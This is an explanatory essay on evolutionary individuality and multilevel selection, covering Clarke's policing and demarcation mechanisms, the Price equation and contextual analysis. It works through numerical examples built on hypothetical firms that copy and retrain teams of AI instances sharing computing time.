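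A demarcation mechanism is anything that increases or maintains an object's capacity to undergo selection alongside other objects of its kind. Colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri*, for example, spread over rocks and often meet. When two colonies meet, they may join their blood vessels and become one. But their immune systems can also act as a demarcation mechanism by destroying the connecting vessels and leaving a barrier of scar tissue, so that the colonies keep separate evolutionary fates.

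An individual must have both kinds of mechanism. A human muscle cell has many mechanisms that keep its own parts from competing, but the body has suppressed the cell's ability to take part in selection, so biologists who study human evolution needn't count muscle cells. Clarke also doubts that ecosystems are individuals. Even if something limits competition inside an ecosystem, the ecosystem doesn't necessarily belong to a population of ecosystems that multiply and vary.

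Both kinds of mechanism change how far Lewontin's conditions hold, by altering how much the parts vary, how much the variation affects reproduction, or how reliably offspring inherit it. The variation needn't be genetic. Aphids carry different strains of the bacterium *Buchnera*, which mothers pass to their young and which affect how many young an aphid has, so selection could act among aphids whose own genes were all the same.

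### Why a capacity and not selection itself?

A group may have these mechanisms while no selection is acting on it. Clarke (2016) explains in *A levels-of-selection approach to evolutionary individuality* why such a group should still count as an individual.

One alternative is to measure individuality by the selection now under way, but this would make it depend on luck, the environment and the size of the population. If all the rabbits in a population happened to have the same number of young one year, there would be no selection among them, and they would stop being individuals until the next year. Another alternative is to look for adaptations, which are evidence of past selection. This helps to explain how something evolved but not to predict what will happen next, because selection may no longer be able to act on a thing it shaped.

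The capacity to be selected as one unit is hard to observe directly, so biologists infer it from the mechanisms. If an animal sets aside its germ cells early in life, for instance, we can infer that its skin cells won't start lineages of their own. But the inference can fail. A mule develops from a single cell and has a separate germ line and a complex immune system, yet almost never has offspring. Clarke therefore requires both the capacity itself and mechanisms that explain it.

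The capacity to be selected as one unit comes in degrees. In *The Units of Life* (2025), Clarke calls it evolutionary potential, the ability to found a new evolving lineage, and describes an ideal "Goldilocks" individual with perfect policing and demarcation. Sexually reproducing animals sometimes come close. Pando, the aspen grove, was clearly one individual when it was young. As roots broke and mutations built up, parts of it gradually gained evolutionary potential of their own, and there is no exact point at which one individual became several. Clarke says whether we count one or several depends on how much error we are willing to tolerate.

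In his review *Ellen Clarke, The Units of Life*, the philosopher John Dupré (2026) objects that a concept of this kind should enable us to count things, and that counting is no achievement if we can choose how to do it. He would rather treat organisms as processes, like rivers, whose tributaries nobody expects to count exactly. But the vagueness does limited harm if the purpose is to predict evolution because, as Clarke points out, a model that leaves out things with a weak capacity for selection makes smaller errors than one that leaves out things with a strong capacity. A fork of an AI deployment that still receives most of its parent's updates is a similar borderline case, and it seems reasonable to call it partly separate.

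### Bottleneck, germ line and integration

Godfrey-Smith assesses collective reproducers, such as animals and bee colonies, by three measures. B is the extent to which each new collective passes through a bottleneck, a narrow stage that may be a single cell. G is the extent to which some parts specialise in reproduction while the rest cannot found new collectives. I is overall integration, which covers division of labour, the parts' dependence on one another and the upkeep of a boundary. According to Prieto, I is low in loose groups whose members could live alone, intermediate in sponges and high in complex animals.

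B and G both count as policing in Clarke's scheme. A single-celled stage removes most of the variation that built up among the parent's cells, and a germ line stops a successful skin cell from having descendants in the next generation. Godfrey-Smith looks for these particular physical features, while Clarke accepts any mechanism that has the right effect. Plants typically lack an early germ line, and a strawberry plant can spread by runners made of many cells, so it scores poorly on B and G when it reproduces by runners. For Clarke, this needn't matter if other mechanisms have the same effect.

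The two accounts disagree more sharply about chromosomes. Godfrey-Smith counts a chromosome as a Darwinian individual even though the cell does the copying. B and G don't apply to chromosomes. I does, but a thing that relies on other machinery to copy it needn't score highly on it. Prieto's comparison doesn't include chromosomes among the things Clarke counts as individuals. Her reason is presumably that the fair division of chromosomes among eggs and sperm suppresses selection between them. She makes an exception for genes that escape this control. The mouse variant *t*, which gets into more than its fair share of sperm, seems to be such a gene, so it could be an individual even though neighbouring genes that are divided fairly are not.

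A checkpoint is in much the same position as a chromosome. Godfrey-Smith's account can include it as a scaffolded reproducer. Clarke's answer would depend on whether the surrounding arrangements allow checkpoints to compete in their own right. Her definition covers only living things, but Prieto sees no reason in principle for this restriction, and without it we can apply Clarke's two tests to software.

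In *Pathways to pluralism about biological individuality*, Sterner (2015) prefers Godfrey-Smith's approach to Clarke's for practical reasons. Biologists can look for a bottleneck or a germ line, but it is much harder to add up the effects of every mechanism that might influence selection. On Clarke's account, any group with one mechanism of each kind counts as an individual to some degree, so a single patch of living matter may contain many overlapping individuals. Sterner admits that Godfrey-Smith doesn't explain why only his three features should matter.

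Looking for physical features could be misleading for AI. A bottleneck reduces variation among a group's members only if they all descend from what passed through it. A developer can start a team of ten different models from one short configuration file, which looks like an extreme bottleneck but leaves the models as different as they were before. Clarke's question about effects is therefore safer.

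### Candidate mechanisms in AI

Suppose a firm runs 20 teams of models and can copy either whole teams or single members. Developers already use several arrangements that could police such teams or mark their boundaries, though usually for reasons such as security or cost. One is a frozen checkpoint, which receives no further training while its instances run. Another is a reward, a score that developers use to adjust models or choose among them. A third is version control, software that records each change to a set of files so that people can restore an old version or develop separate branches.

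| Arrangement | Possible effect on selection within a team | Possible effect on selection between teams |
|---|---|---|
| All instances run from one frozen checkpoint | Removes differences in weights | Removes them between teams too, if every team uses that checkpoint |
| The firm controls who may copy weights | Stops members from spreading alone, if the firm copies only whole teams | Gives successful teams more offspring, if the firm chooses by results |
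| The whole team shares one reward | Stops a member from outscoring its teammates | Creates differences in success, if teams earn different rewards and these affect copying |
| Version control | Lets reviewers reject changes that one member makes to shared instructions | Helps forks to resemble their parents and keeps their histories separate |
| Each team has its own budget | May increase competition for a share of it | Allows successful teams to grow, if budgets depend on results |

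According to Clarke, clonality in nature is "transient and fragile" because mutations soon appear. Copies of a frozen checkpoint stay identical more reliably, since the weights don't change and a developer can compare any copy with the original. But freezing the weights doesn't remove other kinds of heredity. The notes that instances leave for their successors could play the same role as *Buchnera*, the bacteria that aphids inherit from their mothers.

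The frozen checkpoint may also have little internal selection to suppress, since its instances have no offspring of their own. A team of differently fine-tuned models has more potential for internal selection, because people can copy one model and drop another, but such a team doesn't run from a single checkpoint.

The effect of central control over copying depends on how the firm uses it. If the firm copies only whole teams, a model can't leave more descendants than its teammates. If it builds new teams from the best model in each existing team, selection among members may be stronger than it would be without central control. If it forbids all copying, selection stops both among teams and among their members.

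Members of a team that share a reward can still differ, but their differences don't affect their success within the team. An idle member scores no better than a busy one, and its idleness lowers the whole team's score. In ordinary training, however, a reward changes a model's weights, not the number of its copies. A shared reward therefore suppresses selection within the team only if developers also use it to decide which models to keep.

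Version control can weaken demarcation as well as support it. When developers merge two branches, the teams that use them become more alike, as when two *Botryllus* colonies fuse. If the firm regularly merges the best changes from every branch into all 20 teams, the successful changes spread but no team gains an advantage over another, so the units of selection would be the changes rather than the teams.

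Separate computing budgets make teams compete with each other only if the budgets depend on results and successful teams can found new teams. If every team gets the same amount whatever it achieves, no team can expand at another's expense, and a member can gain computing power only by taking it from a teammate.

The arrangements also cover different groups. The frozen checkpoint may cover instances in all 20 teams, the reward covers one team, and a budget might cover a department of several teams. Sterner argues that a mechanism matters more when it causes other mechanisms to act on the same set of parts. In an animal, the skin, immune system and germ line apply to roughly the same cells. A team would come closer to this if one configuration determined which instances share a reward, a budget and a version history.

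In a book chapter on plants, Clarke argues that competition among the parts can benefit the whole under certain conditions, which many plants meet. An AI team might likewise do better if several members propose rival solutions and the team uses the best one. This needn't involve selection among the members, as long as the winner doesn't leave more copies than the losers.

### Do the developer's mechanisms belong to the team?

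The developer makes nearly all these arrangements. Clarke leaves open whether an individual must contain its own mechanisms, and suggests that mechanisms in the environment might be enough, especially early in a transition, if they are stable enough for their effects to be heritable. But Clarke's case against defining individuality by current selection relies partly on the claim that individuality should be intrinsic. Both views are hard to hold without saying which outside influences count. Rainey is more permissive in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, and allows that social or organisational scaffolds might enable a combination of humans and AI to reproduce as a unit.

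Counting mechanisms outside a group makes it harder to say where the group ends. Sterner imagines a heritable parasite living in a clump of identical cells that has room for only a limited number of cells. The potential for selection within the clump is strong if the parasite counts as a member, but almost none if it counts as part of the surroundings, even though nothing physical has changed. Locating the mechanisms wouldn't tell us whether the parasite is a member, because they may be inside or outside the group. The same doubt would arise about a search tool that an AI team uses if the tool competes with the team's models for computing time.

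A mother's control over an embryo's early development, which Clarke lists as a policing mechanism, falls between internal and external control. It acts from outside the embryo but comes from the embryo's own lineage, and a daughter will provide it for her own young. Developers' access rules, by contrast, don't descend from the teams they govern.

We can treat a mechanism as belonging to a team if it would stay with the team after a sale to another developer. A rule in the configuration that members must check each other's changes would stay with the team, but the selling firm's budget and its rules about copying weights would not.

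If selection among groups requires policing and demarcation, it is hard to see how that selection could have produced the mechanisms for them. Clarke answers that the first mechanisms can be very simple and arise by chance. Suppose that a mutation makes some free-living cells slightly sticky, so they form clumps. There is now weak selection among clumps, which may favour those that hold together better, and this strengthens the selection. After many rounds, the clumps could have elaborate mechanisms such as a germ line.

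The process depends on heritable differences in stickiness. Teams could differ in their checking rules and pass them on to their forks, so selection among teams could improve those rules. It couldn't improve a budget policy that applies equally to all 20 teams. The developer's mechanisms can therefore make a team able to undergo selection, but only while the developer keeps them in place, and selection among the firm's teams won't strengthen them.

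### Must a unit of selection be an individual?

Clarke's definition includes some very loose groups, which raises the question of whether selection needs individuals at all. David Hull, who introduced the term "interactor", thought it did, writing that "individuality is inherent in selection processes, not incidental to them". Selection sorts things according to how well they survive and reproduce, so it seems to need things that are distinct, have a location and hold together.

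Prieto calls this the Individuality Assumption and rejects it. For his purposes, an individual has three marks, each of which comes in degrees:

- Unity means that its parts hold together within some boundary.
- Identity means that it is distinct from other things and stays the same thing over time.
- Autonomy means that it exists in its own right and not merely as a part or aspect of something else.

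Prieto then takes eleven concepts of a unit of selection or evolutionary individual and asks how much of each mark they require. The table gives his conclusions for five of them. The reproducer is Griesemer's concept of a unit that passes on material parts and the ability to develop.

| Concept | Unity | Identity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewontin's unit of selection | Hardly any | Hardly any | Hardly any |
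| Replicator | None | Essential | None |
| Reproducer | Some | High | Some |
| Interactor | A little | None | None |
| Bearer of adaptations | Low | Low | Low |

Hull defined an interactor as a cohesive whole. Prieto replies that later authors usually require only that the parts affect one another's fitness. Prieto also finds Hull undecided about whether replicators are individuals, because Hull sometimes suggested that they are but thought they need only a structure that copying preserves.

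Prieto makes a good case that selection doesn't require tightly organised wholes, but an interactor may still need an identity. To say that one group did better than another, we have to be able to tell them apart throughout the comparison. Godfrey-Smith's relaxed sense of "individual" also requires us to know roughly where one ends and another begins. So Hull seems right that selection acts on particular things, though Prieto also seems right that they needn't be much like organisms.

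Some of the dispute is about the word "individual". As Prieto acknowledges, Clarke and Okasha deny that being an individual, in the most general sense, comes in degrees. They would say that a wolf and a pack of wolves are both individuals, although the wolf is more like an organism. If nearly everything we can count is an individual, Hull's claim is probably true but does little to explain what selection requires.

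The weights of an AI model have the three marks to different degrees. They have a definite identity, because anyone with two files can compare them number by number. They have little unity, because a developer can split them among several files or dozens of chips and lose nothing, as long as someone can reassemble them. They have no autonomy, because other machinery has to store, copy and run them. But a replicator needs only identity, so a set of weights can be a unit of heredity without being cohesive.

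The replicator may also be only part of a checkpoint. Dawkins held that the segment of chromosome that counts as a replicator has no fixed length. When developers build a vision-language model around the language part of an older model, that part is the replicator and the rest is new. If some language parts are copied more often because their weights suit this use, that is evidence of selection on part of a checkpoint, but not evidence that the part is an individual in Hull's sense.

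Evidence of greater unity would have to come from the running instances, which interact with the world. Even scattered instances of one checkpoint have some unity by the weak standard for interactors. If the developer retires the checkpoint because one instance did something alarming, the others stop too, even if they have never exchanged a message. They share a fate, as an animal's cells do, but they lack a division of labour and a boundary.

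## How can selection between groups be told apart from selection within them?

A trait can help a group while putting its members with that trait at a disadvantage. Selection between groups then makes the trait more common and selection within groups makes it rarer, but counting the members with the trait shows only the net result. Biologists use two statistical methods to separate these effects, and the methods can give different results for the same population.

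### Two teams that share computing power

Suppose a firm runs two teams of four AI instances. Each instance runs on its own fine-tuned checkpoint, so the firm can copy one without copying the others. Some instances have learned to share spare computing time with their teammates. We write *z* = 1 for an instance that shares and *z* = 0 for one that doesn't. Team A has three sharers and one non-sharer, and team B has one sharer and three non-sharers.

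At the end of the month, the firm replaces all eight instances with copies, each of which has one definite parent. An instance's fitness *w* is the number of copies the firm can be expected to make of it at that point:

*w* = 2 + 6*Z* − *z*,

where *Z* is the proportion of sharers in its team. Teams with more sharers get more done, so the firm makes more copies of their members. But a sharer has less time for its own work, so it leaves one copy fewer than a teammate that doesn't share.

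| Team | *Z* | Copies per sharer | Copies per non-sharer | Total copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 23 |
| B | 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 13 |

Sharers produce 19 of the 36 copies, so their share of the population rises from 50% to about 52.8%. But their share falls within each team, from 75% to 71.7% among A's copies and from 25% to 19.2% among B's. Sharers gain overall because A, which has more of them, produces most of the new generation.

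### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that splits any change in the average value of a trait in a population into two parts, and two years later he extended it to groups.

Suppose a parent with trait *z* leaves *w* copies, which differ from it by *δ* on average. Let E stand for the average over all parents, and let a bar over a letter also mean an average. A parent with many copies contributes more to the next generation, so the new average trait is

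*z̄*′ = E[*w*(*z* + *δ*)] / *w̄*.

If we multiply both sides by *w̄* and then subtract *w̄z̄*, we get

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄* + E(*wδ*),

where Δ*z̄* is the change in the average trait. The first two terms on the right are the definition of the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is positive when members with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The result is the Price equation:

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*wδ*).

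In words, mean fitness times the change in the mean trait equals a selection term plus a transmission term. The transmission term covers every systematic difference between parents and their offspring. Gardner (2020) points out in *Price's equation made clear* that the selection term also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of fitness against the trait. So a trait is under selection only if members differ in it and those differences correlate with fitness, which corresponds to the first two of Lewontin's conditions.

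For now, the copies are exactly like their parents, so the transmission term is zero. The covariance is 0.125, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 4.5 gives the rise of about 2.8 percentage points.

To separate the two levels, let *W* be the average fitness of a team's members. When all teams are the same size, the covariance splits in two:

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E[Cov(*w*, *z*) within each team] + E(*wδ*).

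The first term compares the teams' averages. Team A's members leave 5.75 copies on average, which is 1.25 above the overall mean, and A's proportion of sharers is 0.25 above the mean. Team B is below the mean by the same amounts, so the between-team term is 1.25 × 0.25 = 0.3125. The second term is the average of the covariances inside each team. Sharers leave one copy fewer than their teammates, and the variance of *z* inside each team is 0.1875, so this term is −0.1875. The two terms add up to 0.125.

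*The Price Equation Program* reaches the same result another way, by applying the one-level equation to whole groups, so that the covariance measures selection between groups and the transmission term contains the changes inside them. At the team level, selection among members looks like imperfect inheritance, because 75% of team A's members share but only 71.7% of their copies do.

This split measures a team's success by the number of copies its members leave, so it applies only to MLS1. Bourrat (2016) notes that the same is true of the alternative method described below. To study MLS2, one could apply the one-level equation to whole teams and let *w* be the number of new teams each team founds.

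### Contextual analysis

Now suppose the firm judges each instance purely on its own record, and sharers do better wherever they work:

*w* = 2 + 2*z*.

Team A's members leave 3.5 copies on average and team B's leave 2.5, so the Price equation gives a between-team term of 0.125. But an instance would leave the same number of copies if the firm moved it to the other team. Team A's average is higher only because it contains more of the instances that leave the most copies.

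Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* calls such effects cross-level by-products. They can appear even when the groups are arbitrary. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, points out that Price's formula works just as well with groups an investigator made up. If we sorted the eight instances by file name and three sharers happened to land in the first half, the between-group term would again be 0.125.

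Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth proposed a remedy in 1987, which they borrowed from the social sciences. In contextual analysis, the make-up of a member's group counts as one of the member's own characteristics. The analyst then fits the equation

*w* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*z* + *β*₂*Z* + error,

choosing the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. The coefficient *β*₁ measures how fitness differs between members that have different traits but belong to similar groups. The coefficient *β*₂ measures how it differs between members that have the same trait but belong to different groups. If the copies are exactly like their parents,

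*w̄*Δ*z̄* = *β*₁Var(*z*) + *β*₂Var(*Z*),

and Heisler and Damuth held that group selection requires *β*₂ to differ from zero. When *w* = 2 + 2*z*, it is zero.

Field biologists use contextual analysis to tell selection between groups from selection within them. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* reports a study of aggressive mating that related each male's fitness to his own aggression and to the average aggression in his pool. The researchers counted an effect as group selection only if the pool's average explained part of a male's fitness that his own aggression did not.

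In the original team example, *β*₁ is −1 and *β*₂ is 6. The variance of *z* is 0.25 and that of *Z* is 0.0625, so contextual analysis attributes −0.25 to the members' own traits and 0.375 to their teams. The Price equation gave −0.1875 and 0.3125. The methods agree on the total but divide it differently, by an amount equal to *β*₁Var(*Z*), which is −0.0625 here. This amount is the difference between the teams that comes from their members' own traits. Sharing reduces an instance's copies by one in any team, and team A has more instances that share. The Price equation counts the resulting difference as part of selection between teams, whereas contextual analysis counts it as part of selection on individuals.

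### When every team does equally well

Contextual analysis has a problem case of its own. Suppose the firm makes exactly 12 copies from each team, however well the team performs, and sharers get more of these copies than their teammates:

*w* = 3 + *z* − *Z*.

Biologists call this soft selection. Both teams average three copies per member, so Price's between-team term is zero. But an instance does better with fewer sharers on its team, because sharers take a larger part of the team's quota. *β*₂ is therefore −1, and under contextual analysis this counts as group selection even though the teams do equally well.

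| Copies per member | Sharers in the next generation | Price: between teams, within teams | Contextual analysis: team, own trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 6*Z* − *z* | 52.8% | 0.3125, −0.1875 | 0.375, −0.25 |
| 2 + 2*z* | 66.7% | 0.125, 0.375 | 0, 0.5 |
| 3 + *z* − *Z* | 56.25% | 0, 0.1875 | −0.0625, 0.25 |

Contextual analysis can find substantial group selection where Price's method finds none. Okasha describes 50 organisms, half of them small, in five groups of ten. Each group leaves 20 offspring, and large organisms produce more than their share of them. The proportion of small organisms falls from 0.5 to 0.29. Price's method attributes the whole change of −0.21 to selection within groups. Contextual analysis splits it into −0.35 from individual selection and +0.14 from group selection, because being small reduces an organism's number of offspring, while having small neighbours increases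 it.

Okasha nevertheless prefers contextual analysis, though he doesn't think a conclusive argument is possible. When two traits are correlated, biologists routinely control for one while studying the other, and he sees no reason to treat an individual's trait and its group's trait differently. He grants that selection at a level seems to require fitness differences at that level, as Lewontin held, but replies that this principle holds for MLS2 and not obviously for MLS1.

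That answer is less helpful for deciding whether a team is a unit of selection. If a quota prevents any team from doing better than another, teams are part of the environment in which instances compete. It seems safer to require both a difference in the teams' success and an effect of the team on members with the same trait. The original example has both, and each of the other two lacks one. The between-team term could also be zero without a quota, because sharing might help the sharer and harm its teammates by amounts that cancel out. The numbers would be the same as with a quota, but the teams' averages could start to differ as soon as either amount changed.

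David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober define an organism's group, for a given trait, as the organisms whose trait affects its fitness. Under this definition, there are no groups with respect to sharing when *w* = 2 + 2*z*, so there can't be selection among them. This brings Price's method closer to contextual analysis, but the two methods still disagree about soft selection, where the members of a group do affect one another. The definition could be useful for AI, because instances that compete for the same computers may affect one another's success even if the firm has assigned them to different teams.

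Contextual analysis also works badly one level down, where genes are the members and organisms are the groups. Okasha imagines a gene with two variants. Organisms with two copies of the first variant leave 16 gametes (eggs or sperm), those with one copy of each leave 12, and those with two copies of the second leave 8. In the mixed organisms, 8 of the 12 gametes carry the first variant. So a copy of the first variant ends up in 8 gametes whatever it is paired with, and a copy of the second in 4. Under contextual analysis, all the selection is therefore on genes, even though some organisms leave more gametes than others.

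Okasha concludes that the comparison between levels has limits. A gene succeeds only because its organism does, whereas a group's success in these models is the average of its members' success. AI teams could fit either case. When a firm copies single instances, a team's success is an average, as in the examples above. When it copies whole teams, an instance succeeds because its team does, so it is natural to start by counting how many times the firm copies each team.

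Elisabeth Lloyd and William Wimsatt proposed a different test in the 1980s. They held that there is no selection at a level if all the variance in fitness there is additive, which for groups means that the proportions of each type of member fully explain how well the groups do. The original example is a counterexample, because there is group selection by both methods even though a team's average fitness, 2 + 5*Z*, depends only on the proportion of sharers and rises in a straight line with it. Okasha shows that part of the idea is still correct if we accept contextual analysis. Without a group effect, a group's average fitness must rise or fall in a straight line with the proportion of each type, so a curved relationship would be evidence of a group effect.

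### When retraining outweighs selection

So far, the copies have been exactly like their parents. But developers often retrain a model before running its successor, which can make the transmission term the largest of the three. If the firm trained every new copy to share, the transmission term would be 2.125, almost seven times the between-team term.

The term has a similar role in culture, where people also change what they receive. In a scenario about songs in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, it measures the average difference between people's songs and those of the people who influenced them.

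The transmission term can also cancel selection without any retraining. Suppose some instances share because of their task, not their weights. Their copies will have other tasks, so half of the copies will share, regardless of whether their parents did. The transmission term is then −0.125, and sharers stay at 50%.

Retraining can also make it hard to say how much selection contributed. Suppose the firm retrains only team A's copies, to make them faster, and one in five of the sharers' copies stops sharing as a side effect. The transmission term is −0.4125, larger in size than either selection term, and sharers fall to 43.6% of the population. We can find out what each cause contributed by asking what would have happened without it.

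| Situation | Sharers in the next generation |
|---|---|
| Selection and retraining | 43.6% |
| Selection only | 52.8% |
| Retraining only (every instance leaves 4.5 copies) | 42.5% |

Retraining lowered the proportion of sharers by 9.2 percentage points and selection raised it by 1.1. These effects add up to a fall of 8.1 points, but the actual fall was 6.4. Okasha and Otsuka explain in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* why the separate effects need not add up to the total change. If the members that leave many offspring are also the ones whose offspring change most, the two causes interact, and neither has a separate share of the total. Okasha and Otsuka expect this interaction to be uncommon for mutation but not for genes such as the mouse variant *t*, which distort their own transmission and often harm their bearers.

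They also assume that an organism's fitness doesn't affect how faithfully it passes on its traits, which they consider realistic in biology. It may not be realistic for AI. Suppose the firm retrained team A's copies because that team had been so successful. If the teams had done equally well, the firm might have retrained neither, leaving sharers at 50%, in which case selection lowered the proportion of sharers by 6.4 points. Or it might have retrained both, leaving sharers at 40%, in which case selection raised the proportion by 3.6 points. Nobody could tell which from the records of copies and traits, because the answer depends on the firm's policy.

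### Does the Price equation show any causes?

The Price equation follows from definitions, so it holds for every population, including one in which only luck determines who reproduces. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) recounts that Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield dismissed the equation as a tautology. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer who, asked how the team will win, answers that it will score more goals than the other side. Steven Frank, however, considered the equation's generality a strength.

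The equation alone doesn't predict much, because what happens to the sharers next depends on how the firm forms new teams. If the firm mixes the copies so that every team has 52.8% sharers, the between-team term is zero and sharers drop to about 47.4% in the following generation.

Gardner replies that the Price equation defines selection, for organisms or anything else, which a model of a particular population can't do. He compares the equation to the statement that the aim of football is to score more goals, which a child learning the game needs to hear. This is a fair defence of the equation as a definition, but it doesn't show that the between-group term measures the effect of a cause.

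More recently, van Veelen argued in *The problem with the price equation* (2020) that the terms of the Price equation have a clear interpretation for some simple linear models but not in general. He then derived a family of similar equations in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, one for each statistical model of how fitness depends on a trait. All of them are identities, so the fact that one of them always holds is no reason to prefer it.

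He illustrates this with artificial data on 27,500 parents, whose trait *p* ranges from 0 to 1. In one data set the expected number of offspring is 1 + *p*, and in the other it is 1 + *p*². When he fitted a straight line to the second set, he got a slope of 0.984, although the true formula has no linear term. The corresponding version of the Price equation still held exactly. Including a squared term when fitting the first set did little harm, because its estimated coefficient was only 0.016.

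Contextual analysis has the same weakness. Suppose that only sharers benefit from sharing, and that they benefit more when they have more sharers around them:

*w* = 2 + 4*zZ*.

Contextual analysis gives *β*₂ = 2 when one team has three sharers and the other has one, but *β*₂ = 4 when one has four and the other has two, even though the rule for making copies is the same. Van Veelen regards coefficients that change with the make-up of the population as a sign of the wrong model. In *The Generalized Price Equation*, he proposes choosing among the equations with standard statistical methods for model selection. A comment published with *The general version of Hamilton’s rule* describes the main alternative, which is to keep a short formula and accept that its coefficients depend on how common the trait is. Van Veelen's approach seems more useful for AI teams, because an analyst predicting what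 a new mix of instances will do needs coefficients that stay the same.

A model may fit the data well and still get the causes wrong. Okasha and Otsuka recommend starting with a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. One diagram might have an arrow to a member's fitness only from its own trait, and another might add one from the group's trait. The between-group covariance could be the same in both, but only the second describes group selection. On this view, what the equation's terms estimate depends on which diagram is right.

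*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) is more optimistic. It treats the Price equation as a version of the product rule from calculus, in which the change in a product is the sum of the changes due to each factor. Since each part shows what happens when one factor changes and the other stays fixed, the paper argues that causal attribution follows from first principles, without elaborate machinery. The mathematics is simple, but someone still has to establish that one factor could have changed while the other stayed fixed, which isn't possible for the firm that retrains its most successful team.

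The question of causes also affects the older dispute between kin selection and group selection, which Gardner thinks the Price equation has largely settled because both are ways of dividing the same covariance. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of models of group and multilevel selection, 68 of which discussed whether such approaches are equivalent. Of those 68, three rejected equivalence outright, 12 accepted it without reservation, and 53 held that it depends on the case or that mathematically equivalent models can still explain different things. One person classified all the studies, so the exact counts are open to question, but outright rejection is clearly rare. Martins and Nomura conclude that a split like Price's can be informative about causes if its terms match the process that produced the data.

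### What records would an analyst of AI teams need?

Telling the two apart requires three facts about every instance: whether it shared, which team it belonged to, and how many copies the firm made of it over a fixed period. Team averages are not enough, because different rules can produce the same averages. If team A's members left 5.75 copies on average and team B's left 3.25, the original rule, *w* = 2 + 6*Z* − *z*, fits, but so does *w* = 2 + 5*z*, under which the team makes no difference to a member's success. Parent tags like those on Hugging Face would help with counting descendants, but they don't record which models worked together. If the teams differ in size, the between-team term also has to give more weight to the larger ones.

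To measure the transmission term, the analyst has to test parents and copies for the same trait, before and after any retraining. Parents without offspring have no copies to test, and Price set *δ* to zero for them. Okasha and Otsuka prefer the value *δ* would have had if the parent had reproduced. Biologists can't observe that value, but a developer often can, by copying the uncopied checkpoint, retraining the copy in the usual way and testing the result.

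The analyst would also need many teams. With only two, the analyst couldn't separate the effect of the proportion of sharers from the effects of other differences, such as a larger budget or more patient users. Biologists may need decades to collect data on enough groups. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* draws on 19 years of records of animals' social networks. It compares individuals with others in the same group and year, and groups with the other groups in the study. Its group traits are features of the whole network instead of averages over the members. A comparable trait of an AI team might be whether its members check one another's work.

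AI developers have an advantage over field biologists because they can run experiments. According to Sober, group selection requires that moving an organism to a different kind of group would change its chances. A firm could test this by putting copies of one sharer into many teams like A and many like B. Under the original rule, the sharer would leave 5.5 copies in teams like A and 2.5 in teams like B. Under *w* = 2 + 5*z*, it would leave seven in both. The firm should form the teams at random and, if possible, switch sharing on and off in otherwise identical instances. Otherwise the sharers might also be better programmers, and their teammates would benefit from the programming rather than the sharing.

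## When does a group behave like one agent maximizing its fitness?

Sharing can spread because it helps teams, yet a team of sharers may be nothing like an organism. An animal's eyes, legs and gut all help it leave descendants. Biologists disagree about when a group's traits work together in this way.

In 1966 the biologist George C. Williams contrasted a herd of fleet deer with a fleet herd of deer. A herd of fleet deer escapes wolves only because wolves ate the slower deer and left the fast ones to breed, so the benefit to the herd is accidental. A fleet herd of deer would have traits that evolved because they helped the herd, such as a way of running together that confuses wolves. According to *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis* (Okasha and Paternotte, 2012), Williams used "group adaptation" only for traits that evolved because they helped the group, and called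 the accidental kind "fortuitous group benefit".

Two AI teams with equally good results could differ in the same way. One may do well because each of its models is good at its own job. The other may do well because a developer has copied successful teams as wholes for many rounds, and the members of those teams worked well together. We couldn't tell these cases apart from the results alone.

### From gene frequencies to goals

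*Group Selection* (Gardner, 2017) defines group adaptation as the appearance of design at the group level. *Capturing the superorganism* (Gardner and Grafen, 2009) extended Grafen's formal Darwinism project to make the idea of group adaptation precise. Biologists often predict an animal's behavior by asking what would best serve its reproduction, as if the animal had a goal. Formal Darwinism is an attempt to work out when the mathematics of gene frequencies justifies this shortcut.

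The shortcut treats the animal as an imaginary agent with an optimization programme, a device from economics. The programme consists of the strategy the agent uses, the set of strategies open to it, and an objective function that scores each strategy. Gardner and Grafen made the group the agent. The group's strategy is its phenotype *π*, meaning all its observable traits, and its score *W*(*π*) is its expected reproductive success, averaged over its members. The group's problem is then to

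choose *π* from the set of possible phenotypes so as to maximize *W*(*π*).

This states a goal without implying that any group reaches it. A group adaptation can be far from the best possible trait, perhaps because selection has had too little time. A trait that happens to be best for the group also isn't a group adaptation if it arose for another reason.

Gardner and Grafen tested the six links between the programme and gene frequencies in three kinds of group. In clonal groups, all members are genetically identical. In groups with full repression of competition, members may differ genetically but all have the same expected reproductive success. The third kind has neither property.

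| If… | then… | Clonal groups | Competition repressed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All groups are optimal | no gene is expected to change in frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. All groups are optimal | no rare new variant can spread | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. All groups are equally far from optimal | no gene is expected to change in frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. All groups are equally far from optimal | some rare new variant would spread | Yes | No | No |
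| 5. Groups differ in fitness | each gene changes by its covariance with the groups' relative fitness | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. No gene is changing and no new variant could spread | all groups are optimal | Yes | No | No |

The links depend on the Price equation's within-group selection term. When this term is zero, a gene's expected change in frequency depends only on the success of the groups that carry it, so a score for each group is enough to predict it. The term is zero when group members are clones, because they don't differ genetically, or when repression gives them all the same expected success.

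Suppose that sharing computing time reduces the number of copies an AI instance leaves by two instead of one, so that *w* = 2 + 6*Z* − 2*z*. A team's average is then 2 + 4*Z*, which is highest, at six copies per member, when everyone shares. If a single non-sharer appears in a team of four, it leaves 6.5 copies, because three sharers still help it and it doesn't lose two copies by sharing. Its team's average falls to five, but the non-sharer still leaves more copies than any sharer in the population. A rare variant can therefore spread even though all the teams were optimal, so the second link fails.

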